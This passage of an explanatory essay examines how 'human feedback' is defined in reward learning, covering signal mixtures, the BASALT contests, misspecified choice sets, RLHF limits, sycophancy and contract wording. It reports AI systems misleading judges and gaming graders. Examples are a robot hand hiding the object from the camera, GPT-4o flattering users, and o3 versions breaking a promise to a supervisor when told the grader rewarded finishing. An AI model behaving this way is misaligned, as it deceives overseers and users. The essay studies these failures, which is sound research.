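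They also combined three kinds of signal to teach a robot arm how to trade speed against its distance from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 candidate reward functions and a handwritten one that worked in two training scenes. Many candidates fitted the handwritten function, but some of these moved the arm badly in two other scenes. An improved version of one of the robot's paths ruled out some candidates, and a comparison ruled out more. All the remaining candidates chose the right path in all four scenes. The handwritten function was feedback only in the broad sense, while the improved path was also feedback in the narrow sense.

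A program can also use early signals to decide what to ask about later. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people can attend to only so much while teaching, so their input conveys some features of a task better than others. Their robot chooses comparisons that target the features the earlier input left unclear, and explains what to look at. In simulation, choosing comparisons this way beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the targeted comparisons and the explanations each helped the robot recover the reward function.

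### Mixing six kinds of signal

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* describes a larger test, in ten simulated environments with walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. The researchers generated 10,000 examples of each of six signals:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations
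- comparisons of two descriptions

In one study, researchers trained a reward model on each kind of signal and then a policy on each reward model. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally gave the best policies, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Ordinary comparisons, the usual choice in RLHF, had no general advantage. The researchers admit that descriptions would be hard to collect from real people.

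Mixing the signals had uneven results. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single signal for a running robot called HalfCheetah, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single signal. In an earlier trial on HalfCheetah, every pair of signals that left out corrections did better than either signal alone. The broad sense gives engineers a reason to try mixtures, but adding a signal can make a mixture worse even when the signal is evidence of what the designer wants.

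The weakness of corrections is surprising, because they show more directly than the other signals how the system should have acted. The researchers made corrections and demonstrations from the same recordings, in which an expert program started from the same situation as a weaker one and did better. They paired the expert's run with the weaker program's run to make a correction, and with random behaviour to make a demonstration. Demonstrations also worked better when paired with random behaviour than with other imperfect runs, so a reward model may learn more from two runs that differ a lot. The test was also unfavourable to corrections because the researchers trained each reward model once, in advance. Corrections of a learner's latest mistakes, made while it is still learning, might do better.

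All the signals came from programs. Real people probably make different mistakes with different signals, which matters when deciding how much weight to give each one. *MAVRL* (2026) describes a method that gives each kind of signal its own probability formula and fits a single reward function to all of them, so the weights don't have to be set by hand.

### Counting the human hours

Comparing methods on 10,000 examples each is fair only if the examples take people about the same time to provide. The raters in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiment took three to five seconds per comparison, so 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. A person steering a robot through 10,000 demonstrations would almost certainly need much longer.

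The definition of "feedback" determines whether those hours appear in the budget. Suppose two teams train tray robots to the same standard. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, 3 minutes each | 200 (10 hours) | None |
| Comparisons, 10 seconds each | 1,800 (5 hours) | 3,600 (10 hours) |
| Budget in the narrow sense | 5 hours | 10 hours |
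| Budget in the broad sense | 15 hours | 10 hours |

Method 1 needs half as much human feedback as method 2 in the narrow sense, but 50% more in the broad sense. Both figures are correct, and a reader who sees only one will draw the wrong conclusion about which method saves people's time.

The result also depends on the unit. If the teams count signals instead of hours, method 1 uses less feedback even with its demonstrations included, 2,000 signals against 3,600. Method 1 also uses less if three projects share the recordings, because each project's share is then 3 hours 20 minutes and method 1's total is 8 hours 20 minutes. The clearest report would therefore list each kind of signal separately, with the hours it took and whether the recordings already existed, so that readers can calculate the totals themselves.

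The BASALT organisers did not count the demonstrations they supplied towards their limit on human feedback, although their own footnote classes demonstrations as feedback. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues planned to limit "online human feedback", meaning signals that people give while the agent trains, to roughly five hours per task. In the contest, they allowed ten hours in total, along with four days of computing, when they retrained the leading entries to check them. In 2022 the limit was again ten hours, while the supplied demonstrations totalled over 600 hours.

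There were practical reasons for this. The organisers had to pay for the retraining, and every entrant had the same recordings. But the proposal also says that the limit encourages efficient use of human feedback, yet it left out most of what the footnote defines as feedback. It also left out the images that the 2021 winners, KAIROS, had labelled beforehand. If each label took two seconds, which is only a guess, their 82,000 labels took about 46 hours. None of the top teams that year used online feedback, so the limit did not constrain them.

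In the discussion under the blog post *BASALT: A Benchmark for Learning from Human Feedback*, one of the organisers said readers should still be able to work out the amount of task-specific feedback from a paper's details. Readers can do this with a careful paper, but they have to reconstruct a number the researchers already have.

### What the BASALT contests measured

Entrants could use almost any method, apart from extracting information from the simulator, which was banned. The organisers turned the raters' choices between videos into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for game players, and rescaled them for each task. Each score is relative to that year's other agents, so scores can't be compared across years.

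Shah and colleagues give these scores for 2021. The baseline is an imitation program that the organisers supplied.

| Task | KAIROS (first) | Obsidian (second) | NotYourRL (third) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

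KAIROS won, but it would have come fourth without the waterfall task. The organisers say that another round of judging might have put the top three in a different order, so the result is weak evidence that KAIROS's mixture of labels, imitation and handwritten code works better than Obsidian's pure imitation. Even in the cave task, which the organisers meant to be the easiest, the best agents succeeded far less often than people do.

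In 2022, entrants could start from VPT, a model that OpenAI had trained on online videos and that could already find its way around Minecraft. Milani and colleagues also had two expert players do the tasks, and raters judged them alongside the agents.

| Entry | What it relied on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | Handwritten scripts, about 26,000 labelled images, imitation | 0.73 |
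| UniTeam (second) | Copying actions from the most similar moment in the demonstrations | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | Imitation, with handwritten rules for key moments | 0.06 |
| Baseline | Imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and people's comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and people's comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random actions | | −1.35 |

GoUp scored well above the other agents but far below the human players. It came closest on the waterfall task, where it scored 1.21 against the weaker player's 1.94. On the animal pen task it scored 0.28, while both players scored about 2.5.

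The two teams that used people's comparisons finished slightly below the baseline. This is weak evidence about comparisons in general, because the margin was small and the teams had only a few months to make reinforcement learning work with a large model that KABasalt's members found hard to connect to existing software. The advisers gave both teams research prizes anyway. Milani and colleagues write that KAIROS earned its prize "by closely following the intent of the competition". Under the 2021 footnote's definition, a team that only imitated demonstrations was also learning from human feedback, so that explanation makes most sense if the organisers had something closer to the narrow sense in mind. But the advisers didn't apply that sense strictly, since UniTeam won a research prize for copying demonstrations.

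It is harder to say whether GoUp's scripts were human feedback. Some showed what their writers wanted, as KAIROS's rule for throwing the snowball did. The house-building scripts placed pillars, walls and doors, and so recorded what GoUp's members thought a house should have. Other code had nothing to do with what anyone wanted. GoUp's program lined up the player's view by finding straight edges in the image, and the 2021 KAIROS agent estimated its position from Minecraft's walking speed of about 4.3 metres per second. The footnote covers the first kind of code but not the second.

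Demonstrations also mix wishes with know-how, so the mixture doesn't disqualify code. A recording of somebody building an animal pen shows both that the pen belongs beside a house and how to place a fence. The better objection, which also applied to the snowball rule, is that the agent runs the code without learning from it. The entrants read the task description, worked out what it meant and wrote down the steps, so they did most of the understanding that the contest was supposed to test.

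If scripts count as feedback, the winners of both contests show that learning from human feedback works, even where nothing was learned. Otherwise, the winners were teams that programmed by hand some of what their agents had failed to learn. In the discussion under the blog post, the organiser had predicted that handwritten rules would not be enough without a great deal of effort. That was right about solving the tasks, which no team did, but teams using handwritten rules still won.

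The ranking alone can't separate the contribution of code from that of human signals, so researchers have to compare versions of the same agent built with different ingredients. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) did this in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, where people judged KAIROS's winning entry against a fully learned agent and a fully hand-engineered one. Even their summary makes sense only under the broad definition, since it calls the image labels "additional human feedback", although the labels described Minecraft scenery, not anything an agent had done.

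### When the robot has the wrong list of options

Engineers who put many signals into one formula have to state, for each signal, what the person could have done instead. They can get this wrong, as with the owner who demonstrated the way around because a stepladder blocked the straight route. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors systematically in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). In their example, a shop has two packs of peanuts, and the shopper notices only the expensive one with the flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

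They simulated people demonstrating paths through grid worlds with lava and a goal. For each kind of error, they generated 24 cases in which the person's real options differed from the list the robot assumed. They measured how much reward the robot lost by learning from the wrong list instead of the right one.

| Where the best option was | The robot's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Too short | 0.04 |
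| On both lists | Too long | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Too long | 0.228 |
| Only on the robot's list | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the typical error was harmless. In the first two rows, the losses cancel exactly because swapping the two lists turns one kind of error into the other and reverses its effect. The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, in which case the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. The loss in one such case was 24.7.

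This can happen to the tray robot too. Suppose boxes block the way around the rug and guests are waiting at the door, so the owner has to cross it. The owner can cross once with a full tray or twice with half-full ones, and crossing twice is two points worse whether or not the rug matters. The owner crosses once. That choice gives no evidence about whether the rug matters, so the robot's belief in "avoid" should stay at 0.50. But if the robot assumes the owner could have gone around or stayed in the kitchen, its belief falls to 0.12.

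Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list when in doubt, since a list that was only too long did less harm on average. That would hardly help here, because the real mistake is that the list includes a route the owner could not take. Adding the double crossing raises the robot's belief only to 0.13.

The formula's assumption about how reliably people choose can also be wrong. Freedman and colleagues note that people systematically depart from their best choices, and that any model of them will probably be somewhat wrong. Jeon and colleagues tested one such mistake. Their simulated person could either correct the robot or switch it off, and one version of the robot also learned from which option the person picked. That version learned more when the person had weighed the options. When the person picked at random, it drew conclusions from a meaningless choice and did considerably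 worse. Jeon and colleagues advise engineers to drop the assumption if people seem bad at choosing between kinds of signal.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, adding random errors reduced the accuracy of reward models trained on ratings and comparisons more than that of models trained on descriptions. A single β for every signal is therefore probably wrong as well. Jeon and colleagues' formula allows a separate β for each signal, but each one has to be estimated.

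Engineers can check a model once they have stated it, which is the best reply to these problems. If a person does something that isn't on the robot's list, the list must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues say the robot should fall back on some safe behaviour. They also suggest that the robot could check its list with the person. The first check would miss the error when the owner crossed, because crossing was on the list. The second would catch it if the robot asked whether the way around had been open.

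Asking is hardest for demonstrations. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* points out that a demonstration's set of options may be infinite, so the robot can ask only about the few alternatives that would change its conclusion most. Behaviour cloning needs no list of options, but a robot that cloned the owner's walk would also learn to cross the rug, and its engineers would have no stated assumption to correct.

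## What the definition changes in safety claims, rules and contracts

The meaning of the claim that human feedback cannot make AI safe depends on how "human feedback" is defined. In the narrow sense, the claim is that people's judgements of what a system has done are not enough. The claim is much broader if the term includes any information about what the designers want, because it then also applies to demonstrations, written rules and signals that nobody has invented yet.

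In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) made a detailed case for the narrow claim. They describe the feedback step of RLHF as people evaluating a model's outputs. They list 23 problems and call ten "fundamental", meaning that solving them would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They think better practice could deal with the others, such as careless raters, though they admit the distinction is not sharp.

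A method that is no longer RLHF might still learn from human feedback in the broad sense. The table therefore sorts the ten problems by whether they would remain if a system learned only from demonstrations that people recorded in advance. Casper and colleagues don't sort them this way.

| Fundamental problem | Does it remain with demonstrations recorded in advance? |
|---|---|
| People judge difficult tasks badly | Yes, because they usually demonstrate them badly too |
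| A system can mislead the people who judge it | No |
| Better data costs more | Yes |
| Richer kinds of signal take more effort | Yes |
| A reward function may not capture one person's values | Yes, if a program infers a reward function |
| One reward function can't represent a diverse society | Yes, if a program infers a reward function |
| Reward models can generalise wrongly from correct data | Yes, if a program infers a reward function |
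| Training hard on an imperfect reward goes wrong | Yes, if a program trains on the inferred reward |
| Systems can fail in new situations after correct training | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning tends to favour gaining power | Yes, if reinforcement learning follows |

Switching from judgements of outputs to demonstrations fully removes only the problem of misled judges. Casper and colleagues call the problem of representing a diverse society a limitation of AI alignment in general, not of RLHF in particular. A critic who says that human feedback can't make AI safe because people disagree is therefore talking about human feedback in the broad sense, and collecting demonstrations won't answer the objection. The objection that people are easy to fool is about judgements of outputs.

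Some limits come from the feedback format. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always see that answers of type A are worth 1. Answers of type B are worth 10, but raters recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise think they are worth nothing. Raters therefore prefer A in 60% of comparisons, although B's average recognised value is 4. This happens whether or not the answers came from the system in training, so the example counts against comparisons in both senses.

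### How a system can influence its judge

The argument about misled judges has six steps:

1. A person's judgement of an output depends on the output.
2. An output can earn a better judgement by being better, or by seeming better to the judge than it is.
3. Training responds to the judgement, so it reinforces both kinds of output.
4. On some tasks, seeming better is easier than being better.
5. Training on judgements can therefore teach a system to please or mislead its judge.
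6. A demonstration recorded before the system acted doesn't depend on the system's behaviour, so the system can't improve its results by influencing the person who gave it.

The narrow definition implies that judgements depend on outputs. It doesn't imply that judges are fallible, but there is good empirical evidence that they are. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the object and the camera, because raters watching a flat picture couldn't distinguish this from grasping. They also cite a study in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed over half of the critical errors.

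The tray robot could do the same. Suppose the owner judges it from clips filmed by the front door, and a sofa hides one end of the rug. A robot that crosses the rug behind the sofa looks as if it has gone around, and it arrives sooner. The owner will probably prefer that clip to one of a robot that actually went around. The robot only has to take that path once by chance and get a good mark for it, without any idea of deceiving the owner.

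The argument shows that training on judgements *can* reward misleading the judge. How often this occurs depends on how easily the judge is fooled and how often the system happens to produce an output that fools them.

### Evidence from flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with their mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, then withdrew it because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the clearest practical example of the argument but not a clean test, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent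 data, and thought the changes might have combined to cause the problem.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when training on comparisons makes agreement more common. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x* is:

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*k* · *r*(*y*))

Here π₀ is the model before training, *r* is the reward model's score, and *k* measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model agrees with users' false claims in 30% of its answers and corrects them otherwise, and agreeing answers score one point more. Training raises the share of agreeing answers to 54% with *k* = 1 and to 76% with *k* = 2. If correcting answers score one point more, the share falls to 14% and 5% respectively. A model that never agreed with false claims wouldn't start agreeing with them,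 because the formula only changes how often a model gives answers it could already give.

The result therefore depends on which answers score higher, and raters determine that, though not by simple majority. If their choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model's preference depends on the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correcting one. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses 99% of the time to a tenth, unusually good correction. Its log-odds are 0.41 against each of the nine and −4.60 against the tenth. The average is −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

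Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers produced more agreement as the number of answers grew, while on the rest it produced less.

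They suggest that a rater might prefer an agreeing answer because it seems kinder or more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Only the first reason fits the argument about influence, because a rater who shares the mistake would also make it when writing a demonstration, without any influence from a chatbot.

### Evidence from reward-seeking

Models also learn to satisfy judges that aren't human. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run. An automated grader had scored the model's outputs to supply the rewards. A model that seeks a high score and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers had to separate the two.

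The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of each version on them. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool but could finish only by using it.

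A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model's choices increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences rather than those of users or leadership.

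The evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training on fictional documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. But an early and a late version read the same documents, so differences between the documents can't explain why the late version was much more sensitive to them.

The experiment changes the argument about influence in two ways. First, no person judged the outputs during this training, so the argument does not depend on the judge being human. A system can learn to please any judge whose verdict depends on its output, and replacing raters with a program may only change which judge it learns to please. Second, the model learned from the documents what its developers wanted, as it could from a real memo from the leadership. Such a memo is human feedback in the broad sense.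 The late version of the model had that information and usually acted on what it had read about the grader.

### Whether demonstrations are safer

Demonstrations made beforehand avoid one route to flattery, but they can already contain flattery themselves. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of flattery in three families of small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer when a user objected, how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and how often its advice protected the user's self-image. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the stage that trains on preferred and rejected answers. The "before" figure is for the model that had just been trained on example answers.

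| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Training on preferences raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the flattery was already there from pretraining text or example answers, which count as human feedback only in the broad sense, if at all. OLMo 3's largest later increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came from a further stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check.

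This weakens the claim that human judgements are the main source of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule them out as a cause. The preferred answers were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones in all three model families, by a measure taken from inside the models. Yang and colleagues also point out that many of the example answers were written by larger commercial models that had themselves been through preference training. A demonstration can therefore come before the behaviour of the model trained on it but after the behaviour of the model that wrote it.

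Information given in advance can produce flattery without any further training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a profile of the user directly before the user's question. This raised the rate of inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, by about seven percentage points. The profile gave the models evidence about the user, but nobody had judged an answer.

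A system can also exploit a reward function learned from demonstrations. Suppose a program infers from the owner's walks that the robot's camera should never show the rug under the tray. The robot could satisfy that rule by tilting its camera towards the ceiling and crossing the rug. But the owner would notice at once, because the robot has exploited a gap in the reward function, not in what the owner can see. Casper and colleagues warn that failures of RLHF tend to be ones that people struggle to notice, since training favours whatever people approve of. This difference in how easily people notice failures is the best reason to treat judgements of outputs as a special risk.

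The protection also wears off once people use the system. A chatbot that has spent months telling someone that their business plan is sound will influence the next instruction they write and any example they record for the next version. Demonstrations are independent of a system only if people made them before they had used it or anything like it. By 2026 that condition is hard for chatbot developers to meet, though it is easier for the developers of a robot that nobody has seen before.

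Judgements can also be free of influence from the model in training, as when raters compared two other models' answers last year. The risk therefore depends more on whether the human input responds to the system's behaviour than on whether people compare answers or write demonstrations.

### Whose intent counts

The BASALT footnote refers to what the designer wants, but a chatbot's designer, paid annotators and users may want different things. Jeon and colleagues caution that most systems have many stakeholders, and that combining their preferences ethically is an open problem. They add that a robot with a wrong model of the person it learns from may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

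An annotator's choice is evidence of the designer's intent if the annotator follows the designer's instructions. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers. That made their choices better evidence of what the researchers wanted, but probably worse evidence of what people in general want.

A user's rating is evidence of what that user wants. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company starts from the principles in its Model Spec and uses ratings to help teach models how to apply them. It also says the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback in the update it withdrew. A thumbs-up for flattery, like users' praise for harmful answers, was feedback but poor evidence of what the designers wanted.

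Who judges the answers also affects how much the data rewards flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade how much each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user. They then took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral claims |
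|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Real users strongly favoured answers that endorsed their invalid moral claims, or claims about how others had treated them, while the annotators in the third dataset slightly favoured answers that did not. The prompts and answers also differed between datasets, so the figures don't isolate the effect of who judged the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that training rewards more flattery when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The figures are consistent with this conjecture.

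Pooling everyone's judgements doesn't settle whose intent counts. Suppose ten people watch the tray robot, and six always prefer the way around the rug while four always prefer the way across. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the way around a lead of 0.41 points, the same as if one person mildly preferred it and often chose the other by mistake. If the robot has no other evidence, it will go around every time, and the four will never get what they want. Casper and colleagues report that annotators agree with each other, or with researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time, and that developers usually treat the disagreements as noise.

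### Training towards a "reasonable person"

Shah and colleagues suggested in the BASALT proposal that learning from human feedback could help legislators. They argued that a law can't simply require AI systems to be fair or safe, because nobody knows how to define those words precisely enough for a program. The law could instead require developers to train a system to match the idea of fairness that a "reasonable person" would agree with. In their example, companies could train a recommender system to promote content that people predict would improve the user's wellbeing, and legislators could demand this if companies refused.

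The proposal needs a broad sense of feedback for training. People can convey an idea of fairness by labelling old cases or writing out principles, as well as by judging what a system has just done, and there would be no reason for a law to accept only judgements. But the footnote's definition doesn't quite fit, because it counts information about the *designer's* intent, and the law matters most when a company's intent differs from a reasonable person's idea of fairness. A company that recorded its managers' wishes in detail would have supplied plenty of human feedback in the footnote's sense without doing what the law required.

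Enforcement requires the narrow sense of human feedback, because an inspector has to judge what the recommender recommended, whatever data went into it. If the company trained the system on the inspectors' verdicts, the system could learn to look fair to inspectors, so a regulator would want to keep some verdicts out of training.

Shah and colleagues concede that people may reasonably disagree about wellbeing, and that their method would match only some particular person's predictions. The reasonable person is imaginary, but the data come from real people whom somebody chose, so a law of this kind would also have to specify whom developers must ask.

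A simpler rule requiring developers to "train on human feedback" would achieve little under the broad definition. Shah and colleagues count a handwritten reward function as feedback, so the rule would have allowed the boat that circled in a lagoon. Under the narrow definition, the rule would exclude a driving program that learned only from careful human drivers, even though that program might be quite safe.

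### Disclosure rules and contracts

Casper and colleagues propose that companies disclose how they trained their models, including how they chose evaluators and which types of human feedback they used. Such a rule needs a definition of human feedback, because their own paper uses the term inconsistently. One sentence describes learning from demonstrations as an alternative to "offering feedback", and the next groups demonstrations with preferences and "other types of human feedback". A company that followed the first usage could report its comparisons and leave out thousands of example answers. InstructGPT's developers, for example, could have reported only the rankings.

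In a contract, the definition of "feedback" can determine which data a supplier may use. Suppose a firm buys a chatbot for its staff, and the contract lets the supplier train on "customer feedback". In the sessions that Hong and colleagues sampled, users clicked dislike 65 times and repeated or rephrased about 15,000 questions. If the firm's sessions were like these, a clause covering only deliberate judgements would let the supplier use the 65 clicks. If the clause covered anything a user does in response to an answer, the supplier could also use the 15,000 questions. If it covered any information about what people want, the supplier could use nearly every message, including first questions, which aren't responses to anything the chatbot has done.

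A contract that allows training on feedback but forbids training on conversations causes a problem even if "feedback" means only ratings. A dislike shows that something went wrong, but the supplier can learn little from it without the answer the user disliked, and usually the question too. Lawyers could avoid the problem by listing ratings, written comments, the conversations they refer to and all other conversations, and stating for each whether the supplier may train on it.
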